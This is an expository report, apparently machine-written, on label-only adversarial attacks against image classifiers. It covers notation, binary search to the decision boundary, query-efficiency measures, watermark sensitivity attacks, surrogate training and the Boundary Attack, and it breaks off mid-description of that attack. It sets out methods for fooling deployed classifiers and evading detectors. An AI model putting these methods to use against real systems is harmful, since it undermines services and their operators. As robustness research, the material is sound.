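# Attacking image classifiers that reveal only their top label: the problem, its notation and how the attacks improved

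## What the top label reveals, and how the problem is written

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a class, such as "tiger cat" or "bus". An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered so slightly that a person would still name the same object, but the classifier returns a different class. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) gives the example of VGG-19, a neural network for object recognition, which might correctly label a photograph as a tiger cat but label a copy with slightly different pixel values as a bus.

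Adversarial examples are older than deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces early instances to a 1988 paper and two 2004 papers on the linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013, Szegedy's and Biggio's groups independently found adversarial examples by following gradients, and Szegedy's group coined the name. The gradient of a score is a list of slopes, one for each pixel value, and it points in the direction in which a small change raises the score fastest. Anyone who has a network's weights can compute it exactly.

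An attacker who can only send pictures to a classifier has no such gradient and must work from the answers. In a decision-based attack, also called a hard-label or label-only attack, each answer is only the classifier's top-ranked label, without a score. A query is one picture sent to the classifier, together with its answer. The query budget is the maximum number of queries the attacker may make to attack one picture.

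### From the whole model to a single label

An attacker with white-box access knows the model's architecture and weights and, in NIST's definition, its training data. An attacker with black-box access can do little more than submit inputs and read the outputs. NIST also recognises gray-box cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights.

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) describes several levels of black-box access. At the most informative level, the classifier returns a probability for every class. At the next, it returns scores for only the top k classes, say the top five, and these need not sum to one. At the third, it returns the top k labels in order but no scores, as when a photo application tags a picture. At the most restrictive level, k equals 1 and the classifier returns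 only the top-1 label. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, gives the example of a face-recognition tool that reports "match" or "mismatch".

The less a classifier reveals, the harder it is for an attacker to track progress. Suppose a classifier returns "tiger cat, 0.93" for a picture and "tiger cat, 0.88" after a small change. The attacker can see from the lower score that the change helped, and can keep it. With ranked labels but no scores, the attacker gets a coarser measure of progress, since the class they want may rise from fifth place to third. With only the top label, both pictures come back as "tiger cat", and the attacker sees no progress until the label changes.

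Suya and colleagues point out that even a single score is worth more to an attacker than a single label. An attacker who receives scores can ignore them and run a label-only attack, so in principle more access never makes an attacker weaker. Published results do not fit this principle. Suya and colleagues found only one earlier attack written for top-k scores. They built a better one by adapting Square Attack, a random-search method designed to use scores for all classes, and tested it on targeted attacks with only the top score visible and a limit of 100,000 queries. It clearly beat the earlier top-k method but did worse than an attack that used only labels.

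That result affects how to interpret the query counts. Ilyas and colleagues needed a median of 11,550 queries with all scores visible and 2.7 million with only the top label. The ratio shows how much losing the scores hindered only one family of methods at one date. The information available at each level limits what any attack can do, and the early attacks were far from that limit.

Papers differ slightly in what they mean by "decision-based". In *SurFree*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer apply the term to any attacker who learns the top k labels without scores, and call the case of one label the hardest. Later papers mostly use it for that case alone. *GSBA$^K$* (2025) says that a decision-based attacker sees only the top-1 label, and *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) defines hard-label attacks in the same way.

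Researchers disagree about which level deserves the attention. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) concentrates on score-based attacks, on the grounds that they are generally stronger and harder to defend against. Brendel and colleagues argued for focusing on attacks that use only the top label. They said that deployed systems rarely expose scores (a factual claim that needs its own check), and that a defender can easily ruin a numerical estimate of the gradient by adding randomness to the network or training it so that scores stay flat around each picture. A model defended in this way may look robust only because the attack was too weak. The two positions are compatible, since scores carry more information than labels but a defender can corrupt much of it without changing the top label.

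Two "top-1 only" attacks can start with quite different resources besides feedback from queries. Suya and colleagues also classify attacks by the quality and quantity of the data the attacker starts with, and note separately whether the attacker has a pretrained model. With such a surrogate model, the attacker can prepare an adversarial example offline that may also work on the attacked model, possibly without any queries. An attacker who sees only labels may still have some pictures to start from. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), for example, assumes that the attacker has no surrogate but has at least one picture that the classifier already assigns to the desired class.

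### Notation

The notation of Maho and colleagues is compact and covers everything needed. A picture is a vector $x$ of $D$ numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour value of each pixel. For the usual colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, $D = 3 \times 224 \times 224 = 150{,}528$. The classifier is a function

$$f: [0,1]^D \to \mathbb{R}^C$$

that gives one score for each of $C$ classes. ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in this literature, has $C = 1{,}000$. The top-1 label is the class with the highest score:

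$$cl(x) = \arg\max_k f_k(x).$$

The attacker does not know $f$ and observes only $cl$. The original input is $x_o$, which the classifier labels correctly. The adversarial region $O$ is the set of inputs whose top-1 label meets the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack seeks any wrong label and a targeted attack seeks one label $t$ chosen in advance, so, as Yuan and colleagues write it,

$$O = \{x : cl(x) \neq cl(x_o)\} \ \text{(untargeted)}, \qquad O = \{x : cl(x) = t\} \ \text{(targeted)}.$$

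The targeted region lies inside the untargeted one and is usually far smaller, since it belongs to one class of the 999 wrong ones. That is why targeted attacks cost more. Membership of $O$ does not require that the classifier be wrong in any deeper sense. A photograph of an actual bus lies in $O$ when $x_o$ is a cat. It is simply a long way from $x_o$, and the attack consists in getting closer:

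$$x_a^\star = \arg\min_{x \in O} \lVert x - x_o \rVert.$$

The decision boundary $\partial O$ separates $O$ from the rest of the input space. The closest adversarial input always lies on this boundary, because from any point deeper inside $O$ the attacker could still move towards $x_o$. Maho and colleagues cite experimental evidence that for deep networks the boundary is rather smooth and only slightly curved, so it is roughly flat near a boundary point $x_b$. The normal vector $n$ is the unit vector perpendicular to this flat surface, pointing into $O$. Near $x_b$, a point $y$ is adversarial when $y^\top n \geq x_b^\top n$, meaning that $y$ is at least as far along the direction of $n$ as $x_b$ is.

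An attacker must be able to check from the classifier's answers whether the goal has been met. Brendel and colleagues mention top-k misclassification, in which the correct class must drop out of the classifier's first k guesses. An attacker who sees only the top label cannot tell whether this has happened and so cannot use it as a goal, though an attack might achieve it by accident.

Other papers use different letters for the same things, and some of their notation conflicts. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) uses $f$ for the label, while most other papers use it for the scores. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) defines a margin $S$. For an untargeted attack, $S$ is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the original class. It is positive inside $O$, negative outside and zero on the boundary. The attacker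 can see only the sign of $S$, written $\phi$, which is $+1$ if the altered picture meets the goal and $-1$ if it does not.

| Quantity | Maho and colleagues | Brendel and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | $x_o$ | $o$ | $x_0$ | $x^\star$ |
| Altered input | $x_a$ | $\tilde{o}$ | $x$ | $x'$ |
| Scores | $f(x)$ | $F(o)$ | $Z(x)$ | $F(x)$ |
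| Top-1 label | $cl(x)$ | $y_{max}$ | $f(x)$ | $C(x)$ |
| Goal met | $x_a \in O$ | criterion $c(\cdot)$ holds | $f(x) \neq y_0$ or $f(x) = t$ | $\phi(x') = 1$ |
| Boundary | $\partial O$ | no symbol | no symbol | $\mathrm{bd}(S)$ |

### An example in the plane

Most of the ideas in this field survive a reduction to two dimensions, where one can check them by hand. Let the original input $x_o$ be the origin of an unbounded plane, and let the adversarial region be

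$$O = \{(x, y) : 0.6x + 0.8y \geq 3\}.$$

The boundary is a straight line with normal vector $n = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1 because $0.36 + 0.64 = 1$. The nearest adversarial point is (1.8, 2.4), at a distance of 3 from the origin in the direction of $n$. The attacker knows only the origin and one adversarial point, (10, 0), but can ask whether any other point lies in $O$.

The distance of 3 is the ordinary length, or $\ell_2$ norm, which is the square root of the sum of squared coordinates. The other common measure is the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any single coordinate, and it makes a different adversarial point the nearest. The largest change is 2.4 at (1.8, 2.4), but only 2.143 at (2.143, 2.143), which is also on the boundary. No adversarial point has a smaller $\ell_\infty$ norm, because the norm counts only the largest change and so doesn't increase when the other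 coordinate moves equally far. An attack tuned for one norm therefore doesn't exactly solve the problem for the other, although the difference is small here, since the second point has an $\ell_2$ length of 3.03.

An $\ell_2$ distance can exceed the $\ell_\infty$ distance by a factor of up to $\sqrt{D}$, which is about 388 for the usual colour image. Ilyas and colleagues allow each pixel value to change by at most 0.05, or about 13 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Changing every value by that much produces a picture at an $\ell_2$ distance of 19.4 from the original. To make $\ell_2$ distances easier to interpret, Chen and colleagues suggest dividing them by $\sqrt{D}$ and multiplying by 255. Their median $\ell_2$ distance of 0.559 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures with $D = 3{,}072$, then comes to about 2.6 steps per colour value. Whichever norm a paper uses, the distance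 between the original and the altered input is called the distortion.

### Why small steps teach nothing

With scores, the standard way to recover a gradient is by finite differences. Take a small step of size $\beta$ in a direction $u$, compare the score $F$ before and after, and divide:

$$\frac{F(x + \beta u) - F(x)}{\beta}.$$

The result approximates the slope of $F$ along $u$. In the plane, suppose the attacker could see the margin $S = 0.6x + 0.8y - 3$. It is $-3$ at the origin, $-2.4$ at (1, 0) and $-2.2$ at (0, 1). The slopes are therefore 0.6 and 0.8, which form the normal vector, and the starting value of $-3$ gives the distance to the boundary, so three queries solve the problem. Real scores are not linear, so an attacker has to repeat the procedure, and changing one pixel value at a time would take 150,529 queries for each gradient. Ilyas and colleagues instead estimate the gradient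 by adding random noise to all the pixels at once, weighting each noise pattern by the score it produces, and averaging the weighted patterns. They report needing two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier gradient estimates.

If the attacker sees only the label instead of the margin, the queries at the origin, (1, 0) and (0, 1) all return "not in $O$". Both differences are then zero, and so is the estimated gradient. The same problem occurs on the adversarial side. The point (10, 0) lies 3 inside the region, so any step shorter than 3 returns "in $O$". The function $cl$ is piecewise constant and jumps at the border between class regions, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the border, where it matters. Cheng and colleagues make the same point about the loss, which a white-box attack would minimize. The loss is continuous when computed from scores but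 becomes a step function when computed from labels, so gradient methods cannot minimize it. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) names this discontinuity as the central difficulty of hard-label attacks.

The attacker can instead work close to the boundary, where small steps do flip the label, but the starting point must be very close. In a space of 150,528 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one, so a random step of length $\delta$ typically moves only about $\delta/388$ towards or away from the boundary. Chen and colleagues use an inequality to bound the chance that a random step crosses the boundary. If a point inside $O$ is one hundredth of the step length from the boundary, the chance that a random step leaves $O$ is below three in 10,000. An attacker who tried a thousand random steps from that point would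 most likely see the same label every time.

A label from 1,000 classes carries at most $\log_2 1000$, or just under 10, bits of information. Most attacks use at most one of these bits because they check only whether the goal is met, which is the function $\phi$. An untargeted attack, for example, treats two wrong labels such as "bus" and "lynx" as the same answer. A yes-or-no answer yields a full bit only when both replies are equally likely beforehand. If the chance of a flip is one in 10,000, a query yields about 0.0015 bits on average. Good label-only attacks therefore work largely by choosing queries whose answers are uncertain.

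By the same accounting, finding just the sign of every component of an arbitrary normal vector takes at least 150,528 yes-or-no queries, because each of the 150,528 pixel values adds one bit. An attack that succeeds with a few hundred queries cannot have determined the normal vector in that detail. It either uses a roughly correct direction or relies on assumptions about pictures and classifiers that rule out most candidates from the start.

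Relying only on the top label has one advantage for the attacker, which is that the classifier does not need to have a gradient. Cheng and colleagues ran their attack against gradient-boosted decision trees, whose output is piecewise constant, so gradient-based methods cannot attack them even with full access.

### Binary search between two pictures

An attacker can use labels to efficiently find where the label changes on the line between a non-adversarial picture and an adversarial one. Nearly every method in this history relies on this search.

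It needs an adversarial input $y_0$ to begin with, at any distance. For a targeted attack, any picture of the target class will do. For an untargeted attack, Brendel and colleagues draw every pixel value at random until the classifier returns a wrong label, and Chen and colleagues blend increasing amounts of noise into the original until the label changes. The points between the two pictures are the blends

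$$y_\lambda = \lambda x_o + (1 - \lambda)\, y_0, \qquad 0 \leq \lambda \leq 1.$$

The attacker queries the blend halfway between the two ends of the interval. If the blend is adversarial, it replaces the adversarial end; otherwise it replaces the other end. Each query halves the interval and leaves one end on each side of the boundary. Once the interval is no longer than a tolerance $\tau$, the attacker keeps the adversarial end. For a starting distance $L$, this takes $\log_2(L/\tau)$ queries, rounded up.

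In the plane, the search runs from (10, 0) towards the origin, so $L = 10$, and a tolerance of 0.01 requires 10 queries. The first query, at (5, 0), is adversarial, since $0.6 \times 5 = 3$. The next three, at 2.5, 3.75 and 4.375 along the axis, are not adversarial, and the remaining six close in from below until the interval runs from 4.990 to 5. The first query landed exactly on the boundary, but the attacker could not know this, because a point on the boundary and a point deep inside $O$ return the same label. The attacker therefore used the other nine queries to check that there was nothing closer. Each halved the remaining interval, which is the most a yes-or-no question can achieve when nothing else is known about where the boundary lies.

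On real images attackers often want far more precision. Chen and colleagues tie the tolerance to the dimension because their next step works only very near the boundary. They stop when the remaining fraction of the line falls below $D^{-3/2}$ in the $\ell_2$ case and $D^{-2}$ in the $\ell_\infty$ case, which takes 26 and 35 queries for the usual colour image. The number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the dimension, so each search needs few, but they add up in an attack that repeats the search dozens of times.

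For the $\ell_\infty$ norm they also replace the straight line with another path. They cap every change at a common limit, rather than shrinking all the changes in proportion, and search for the smallest limit that leaves the picture adversarial. In the plane, the straight line from a starting point of (10, 4) to the origin meets the boundary at (3.26, 1.30), where the largest change is 3.26. With a cap, the search passes through points such as (5, 4) and (3, 3) and ends at (2.143, 2.143), the best possible $\ell_\infty$ answer. This example favors the method because the starting point is positive in both coordinates, as the best answer is.

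Binary search always finds a crossing, but not necessarily the nearest one on the line. Suppose $O$ also contained a thin band between 3.8 and 4 on the axis. The search would still query 5, 2.5, 3.75 and 4.375, miss the band, and end at 5. To guard against this, Cheng and colleagues start their attack by walking outwards from the original in equal steps until the label changes, and then halve the interval. With steps of 0.2, the walk would reach the band on its 19th query, and five more would locate its edge to within 0.01. This takes 24 queries in total, compared with 10 for the binary search that missed the band. Later in the attack, when the boundary in a new direction is probably close to where it was in the last one, they begin at the old distance and widen the interval by 1 per cent at a time, which takes fewer queries than starting afresh.

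After the search in the plane, the attacker has an adversarial point at distance 5, but the smallest possible distance is 3. More queries along the same line will not close that gap, because the line points in the wrong direction. The distance to a flat boundary along a given direction is 3 divided by the cosine of the angle between that direction and the normal vector. For (1, 0) the angle is about 53 degrees and its cosine is 0.6, which gives the distance of 5. Cheng and colleagues treat this distance as a function of direction, the ray distance $g(\theta)$, and minimise it. In two dimensions, trying a few directions would be enough to find the minimum. In 150,528 dimensions it is not, and almost all of the new ideas in later attacks concern how to choose the next direction.

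### Three ways to state how efficient an attack is

It is natural to measure an attack by the number of queries it uses, because a service can charge for queries, limit them or monitor them. When Ilyas and colleagues wrote their paper, one commercial image service charged upwards of 2.40 dollars per 1,000 predictions beyond the first 2,500, so attacking a single picture with a million queries would have cost about 2,400 dollars. Chen and colleagues add that an operator may treat a burst of near-identical queries as fraud.

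A count of queries means little without the distortion it bought, and papers combine the two in different ways. Let $P(q, \varepsilon)$ be the share of tested inputs for which an attack has found, within $q$ queries, an adversarial example with a distortion of at most $\varepsilon$. The usual figures are all readings of this one function:

- Distortion after k queries fixes $q = k$ and reports the $\varepsilon$ at which $P$ reaches one half, the median distortion. Chen and colleagues give it at 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 queries.
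- Queries to a fixed distortion holds $\varepsilon$ constant and reports the $q$ at which $P$ reaches one half. Ilyas and colleagues do roughly this, with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ in the $\ell_\infty$ norm.
- Success rate within a budget fixes both and reports $P$ itself. Yuan and colleagues do so for budgets of 500, 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 queries.

The choice of query budget can decide which attack looks better. Chen and colleagues compared two older methods, Boundary Attack by Brendel and colleagues and Opt by Cheng and colleagues, on a ResNet-50 network trained on ImageNet. After 5,000 queries Opt was well ahead, with a median $\ell_2$ distortion of 13.9 against 32.0. After 20,000 queries Boundary Attack was ahead, with 2.7 against 5.3. A paper that reported only one of these budgets could be accurate but would miss the reversal.

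For a fixed distortion, a classifier's accuracy under attack is its ordinary accuracy multiplied by one minus the attack's success rate. If a network classifies 70 per cent of pictures correctly and an attack succeeds on half of those, its accuracy falls to 35 per cent. Accuracy under attack also depends on the query budget. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* counts a run as failed if it finds no valid example within its budget, and focuses on budgets under 100 queries, at which many older attacks have barely begun.

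A few pictures that are hard to attack can raise a mean without changing the median. A median number of queries can also exclude the failures. If an attack succeeds on 60 pictures out of 100, the median over its successes describes about the 30th easiest picture, while the median over all 100 describes about the 50th, which may have needed many times as many queries. Brendel and colleagues report the median of the squared $\ell_2$ distance divided by the number of dimensions, $D$. To compare their figures with a plain $\ell_2$ distance, a reader has to check that both papers scale pixel values alike, then multiply by $D$ and take the square root.

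Plotting distortion against queries avoids most of these problems and also shows a pattern that single readings miss. Maho and colleagues plotted such curves for several attacks on one picture of a lizard and found long plateaus. During a plateau, the attack uses its queries to work out a direction and leaves the adversarial example unchanged. Then the distortion drops suddenly. A reading at 1,000 queries may fall just before or just after such a drop.

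## 1997–2017: finding a boundary from yes-or-no answers

People were attacking digital watermark detectors, which return a single label, two decades before anyone attacked a deep network using only the label it returns. A watermark is a faint pattern that an owner adds to a picture to recognise copies later. In the simplest scheme, the pattern is random noise, and the detector multiplies the picture by the pattern, pixel by pixel, and adds up the products. It returns "present" if the sum exceeds a threshold and "absent" otherwise. A media player that enforces copyright may contain such a detector, and anyone who owns the player can test as many pictures as they like.

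For an attacker, this detector is a classifier with two classes. The watermarked picture is $x_o$, the adversarial region $O$ contains every picture in which the detector finds no mark, and the attacker wants the nearest point of $O$. *Forgotten Siblings* (Quiring, Arp and Rieck, 2018) showed that removing a watermark and evading a classifier are the same optimisation problem, which two research communities had worked on without noticing each other. The settings still differ, because a watermark designer can shape the boundary almost freely, while a classifier's boundary has to fit its training data. The watermark problem also has no useful white-box version, since an attacker who knows the pattern can already remove the mark.

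### One pixel at a time

Cox and Linnartz discussed the danger of public watermark detectors in *Public watermarks and resistance to tampering* (1997). Attacks that exploit such a detector's sensitivity to slight changes became known as sensitivity attacks.

The simple detector above has a flat boundary and a fixed weight for each pixel. The attacker first uses one binary search to degrade the picture until the detector only just finds the mark. Changing a single pixel can then change the answer. If raising a pixel's value turns "present" into "absent", that pixel has a negative weight; otherwise its weight is positive or too small to matter. One query therefore gives the sign of one weight. A grey picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 262,144 weights, so the attacker needs about that many queries. By the counting argument of the last section, no attack can find an arbitrary set of signs with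 fewer.

Linnartz and van Dijk (1998), in *Analysis of the Sensitivity Attack against Electronic Watermarks in Images*, found that each experiment leaks up to one bit of information and proposed a way to reduce the leak by orders of magnitude. One defence in the watermarking literature is to return arbitrary answers in a band around the boundary. Quiring and colleagues note that attackers can get past this defence by using a substitute boundary inside the band.

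Later work confirmed that attacks take more work as the signal grows. *New sensitivity analysis attack* (2005) gives a procedure that needs at most $n + 1$ operations for a signal of dimension $n$. According to *On the fundamental tradeoff between watermark detection performance and robustness against sensitivity* (2006), the number of detector calls is generally linear in the signal size, both for simple correlation and for a wide class of detectors.

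### The Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack

Comesaña, Pérez-Freire and Pérez-González (2006), in *The blind Newton sensitivity attack*, dropped the assumption that the attacker knows what kind of detector is in use. Their method needs only the binary output. It starts from a random direction $t$ and searches for the factor $\beta$ at which $x_o + \beta t$ reaches the boundary. The squared distance to the boundary along $t$ is then

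$$\gamma(t) = \lVert \beta t \rVert^2,$$

which is the square of the ray distance $g(\theta)$. The attacker changes one component of $t$ by a small amount $\epsilon$, repeats the search, and computes

$$\frac{\gamma(t + \epsilon e_i) - \gamma(t)}{\epsilon},$$

where $e_i$ is a step of length 1 in component $i$ alone. After doing this for every component, the attacker has an estimated gradient of $\gamma$ and moves $t$ against it. Finite differences, which fail on raw labels, work here because the binary search has already turned a series of labels into a distance, and the distance changes gradually with the direction.

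For a flat boundary at distance $h$ with normal vector $n$, one can write the gradient out:

$$\gamma(t) = \frac{h^2 \lVert t \rVert^2}{(n^\top t)^2}, \qquad \nabla\gamma(t) = \frac{2h^2}{(n^\top t)^2}\left(t - \frac{\lVert t \rVert^2}{n^\top t}\, n\right).$$

Moving against this gradient subtracts some of $t$ and adds some of $n$, so the direction turns towards the normal vector. With a step of exactly $(n^\top t)^2 / 2h^2$, $t$ cancels, leaving a multiple of $n$.

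In the plane of the last section, where $n = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $h = 3$, take $t = (1, 0)$. The boundary is 5 away along $t$, so $\gamma = 25$. Lengthening the first component doesn't change the direction, so $\gamma$ stays the same. Raising the second component to 0.01 shortens the distance to 4.934, so $\gamma$ drops by 0.651 and the estimated slope is $-65.1$ (the exact value is $-66.7$). A step of 0.02 then gives the direction (1, 1.30), along which the boundary is 3.000 away, the minimum to three decimals. The result depends on the step size. The published code starts with a step of 10 and shrinks it only until the distance is below its starting value. Here it would accept 10 immediately, turn the direction almost straight up, and stop at a distance of 3.75.

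The "Newton" in the name refers to a version that also estimates second derivatives, which measure how the slope changes. *Putting Reproducible Signal Processing into Practice*, by Barni, Pérez-González and colleagues, reports that a laboratory in Siena reprogrammed the attack from a description supplied by its inventors in Vigo. The Siena group ran it without the second derivatives against four detectors, on random signals of 2,048 samples. For three detectors, the final distortion was virtually the same as in the original tests. The fourth result differed, but most of the gap closed when the Vigo group also left out the second derivatives. The Siena group therefore largely reproduced Vigo's results, although Barni and colleagues say the original paper lacked the detail needed to reproduce the attack exactly.

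### What it cost on real pictures

A public contest, Break Our Watermarking System, ran from December 2005 to June 2006. Entrants had to remove the watermark from three 512-by-512-pixel pictures with as little damage as possible. For the first three months they had only a detector for each picture, which at first they could call only a limited number of times a day. The organisers then published the watermarking method.

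Comesaña and Pérez-González (2007), in *Breaking the BOWS Watermarking System*, tested the Blind Newton attack on these pictures. The attack needed too many calls to run through the contest's server, so they found the secret key by trying keys on their own computer for nine days, then ran the detector locally as often as they wanted. The attack used only the detector's yes-or-no output, but nobody had shown that an outsider could make that many calls.

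They do not give the total number of calls, but their settings imply a minimum. At the distances involved, each binary search takes at least 17 calls to reach the stated tolerance, and one full iteration needs a search for each of 262,144 components, so each picture takes more than four million calls. The contest measured damage by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels, which rises as the altered picture gets closer to the original. The last column below converts PSNR into a root-mean-square change per pixel on the scale from 0 to 255.

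| Attack | Detector calls | PSNR on the three pictures | Change per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind Newton, one full iteration | over 4 million | 56.3, 57.0 and 58.2 dB | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Blind Newton, 4,096 components only | about 70,000 or more | above 40 dB | under 2.6 |
| Earl | slightly over 1,500 | about 38, 35 and 36 dB | 3 to 5 |

The middle row is possible because the attacker can set the unmeasured components of the gradient to zero and still go downhill. The last row comes from *Tangential sensitivity analysis of watermarks using prior information* (Earl, 2007). Earl followed the boundary instead of estimating its normal vector, and scaled his search directions with a model of which changes the eye overlooks. He used thousands of times fewer calls but ended up with roughly ten times the distortion. Comesaña and Pérez-González attribute much of the reduction in calls to his model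 of the eye.

The most precise results were also fragile, because an attack that minimises distortion stops right at the boundary, where a small later change can undo it. A reviewer copied the attacked pictures from the paper's PDF and fed them to the detector, which found the mark again in two of the three. Comesaña and Pérez-González think that copying had smoothed the pictures, and that the smoothing removed more of the attack than of the mark.

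### How much of the later method was already there

Maho and colleagues claim that this literature, which they date back to 1997, already contained all the ingredients of modern label-only attacks: binary search to the boundary, estimation of the gradient there, and dimension reduction. It certainly contained binary search. Comesaña and Pérez-González list its steps, and Westfeld (2006), another entrant, also located the boundary by repeatedly halving an interval.

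The Blind Newton attack already estimated gradients, though it needed more queries to do so than later attacks. Maho and colleagues call HopSkipJumpAttack of 2019 very similar to it, and both attacks alternate between finding the boundary and estimating a direction. But the Blind Newton attack runs a binary search for each pixel, while HopSkipJumpAttack changes all the pixels at random and averages the labels. The Blind Newton attack minimises the distance to the boundary along a direction, and in this respect it is closer to the 2018 method of Cheng and colleagues.

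The evidence for dimension reduction is weaker. The contest's watermark occupied only 12 of the 64 frequency components in each block of 8 by 8 pixels, and several entrants worked this out. Craver's team, which won the first stage, worked it out by damaging the pictures as heavily as possible while the detector still found the mark. Comesaña and Pérez-González point out that searching only those 12 components would have made their attack more than five times faster, but they did not try it. They did erase the other 52 components from their finished attack, which improved the result by less than 2 dB, so the full search had already found the right components, though without the speedup. An attacker can also discover which components a watermark uses, whereas restricting an attack on an image classifier to a low-frequency subspace relies on a guess about what networks respond to.

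Earl's attack is the one most similar to the earliest label-only attack on deep networks. Maho and colleagues note with some surprise that this attack, the last from the watermarking community, used random directions without estimating a gradient, just as Brendel and colleagues did ten years later.

### Spam filters and proofs about queries

Researchers studying spam filters proved theorems about the same problem. Dalvi and colleagues (2004) modelled filtering as a game between a spammer and a filter, but they assumed the spammer knows the filter's parameters, so their analysis gives no bound on the number of queries.

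Lowd and Meek (2005) studied how many queries an attacker needs against linear classifiers, which give each feature of a message a weight and compare the weighted sum with a threshold. They proved that an attacker can get close to the smallest successful change with a number of queries that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of features. If the features are continuous, the attacker can get as close to the smallest change as they like, and if they are yes-or-no features, such as whether a word occurs, the attacker can find a change at most twice as large as the smallest.

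The plane shows why linear classifiers are easy to attack. A search along the horizontal axis meets the boundary at 5, and one along the vertical axis meets it at 3.75. The classifier's weights are inversely proportional to these distances, so their ratio is 0.6 to 0.8, and two searches recover the whole normal vector. At 10 queries each, the two searches take 20 queries. With $D$ features, the attacker needs $D$ searches. Lowd and Meek measure the size of an attack as a weighted sum of the changes to the features. This makes the attack easier still, because the smallest attack then changes only the feature whose classifier weight is largest relative to its weight in that sum. If the sum weights both features in the plane equally, moving 3.75 straight up is a smaller change than moving to (1.8, 2.4), the nearest point in ordinary distance, where the changes add up to 4.2.

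Nelson and colleagues (2012) extended the result to classifiers that split the input space into two regions, one of which is convex. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. They proved that when the cost is a sum of changes, the attacker again needs only a polynomial number of queries to come near the lowest cost and does not have to reconstruct the boundary.

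Neither theorem covers the problem in this report. When $O$ is convex, an attacker who keeps reducing the distance will end at the nearest point, because the distance has no other local minimum. Nothing in a deep network makes $O$ or its complement convex. The thin band in the last section, which a binary search jumped over, is a small example of a region that isn't convex. Reconstructing the boundary also fails, because a flat surface measured at one point of a network's boundary describes the boundary only near that point. Brendel and colleagues therefore set this work aside as specific to linear and convex-inducing classifiers.

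Even convexity would not always help with $\ell_2$ distance. Suppose the classifier gives the original label to a ball of radius 1 around $x_o$, except for a cap that a plane cuts off at distance 0.5 from $x_o$. The remaining region is convex, and the nearest adversarial input is 0.5 away. But every direction that misses the cap meets the boundary at distance 1, so an attack cannot tell from those distances where the cap is. In 150,528 dimensions, the chance that a random direction hits the cap is below one in $10^{9000}$. Attacks on deep networks have no guarantee against such a shape and depend on boundaries being easier to search.

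### Training a surrogate on the answers

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot et al., 2017) used the labels to train a surrogate model instead of tracing the boundary around one picture. The attacker queries the attacked model for the labels of a small set of inputs and trains a network on them. The attacker then uses this network's gradients to shift each input slightly in the direction that most changes the network's output for that input's label, queries the attacked model for labels on the new inputs, and trains again. Each round adds synthetic inputs near the surrogate's decision boundary. Finally, the attacker makes adversarial examples on the surrogate with an ordinary white-box method and hopes that they also fool the attacked model.

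Their best-known test was on a classifier of handwritten digits that an online service had trained for them and that returned only labels. They used 6,400 queries to train the surrogate, and the service then misclassified 84.24 per cent of the adversarial examples made on the surrogate. The 6,400 queries aren't comparable with the query counts in the last section, because they are made only once, however many pictures are attacked. They average 6.4 per picture for a thousand pictures, but an attacker with only one picture still needs all 6,400. Maho and colleagues, following Ilyas and colleagues, complain that the attacker uses a considerable number of queries before producing a single adversarial example.

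Brendel and colleagues doubted that the method would scale. They wrote that it works well on datasets such as MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, where members of a class look much alike. Nobody had yet shown it working on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. A few thousand synthetic inputs can cover the ways of writing a 5 much better than they can cover photographs of every breed of dog in every pose. An earlier method by Biggio and colleagues (2013) also trains a surrogate on labels from the attacked model, but Brendel and colleagues did not count it as a pure decision-based attack because it requires knowledge of the distribution of the training data.

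Their doubt came from a lack of evidence, and Quiring and colleagues soon supplied a little from watermarking. They trained a small network to imitate a watermark detector called Broken Arrows, using 40,000 greyscale photographs of 96 by 96 pixels, half of them watermarked. Attacking the imitation removed the mark from all 250 test pictures, at an average PSNR of 39.4 dB. These were natural images, but the surrogate had only two classes to learn, and the attacker knew in advance that the mark was in the high frequencies. The attacker also needed many times more labelled pictures than Papernot and colleagues had used. Later attacks used surrogates' gradients to help choose which direction to query next.

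## 2017–2018: the first label-only attacks on deep networks

Two groups showed at about the same time that top-1 labels alone are enough to attack networks that classify ImageNet photographs. Brendel and colleagues took random steps along the decision boundary and kept those that helped, much as Earl had done with watermarks. Ilyas and colleagues combined many labels into a substitute for the missing score and followed its gradient. Both attacks needed over a million queries per picture for their main published results.

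### A random walk along the boundary

The method of Brendel and colleagues, the Boundary Attack, starts from any adversarial input, such as random noise or a photograph of the target class. The attacker then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random change to every pixel value and scale the whole change to a small fraction $\delta$ of the current distance from $x_o$.
2. Pull the result back onto the sphere around $x_o$ that passes through the current point, so that the move is purely sideways and leaves the distance as it was.
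3. Query the new point. If it is not in $O$, discard it and draw again.
4. If it is in $O$, move a small fraction $\epsilon$ of the distance towards $x_o$ and query again. If the picture is still adversarial, it becomes the current point. Otherwise, return to the old one.

In the plane of the earlier example, the attacker's binary search ended at (5, 0), on the boundary. A sideways step with $\delta = 0.1$ leads up to (4.98, 0.50) or down to (4.98, −0.50), both still 5 from the origin. The upper point is adversarial, since $0.6 \times 4.98 + 0.8 \times 0.50 = 3.38$, and the lower one isn't. From the upper point, a step of 5 per cent towards the origin stays inside $O$ and cuts the distance to 4.75. The attacker could have moved up to 11 per cent, but would need more queries to find that out.

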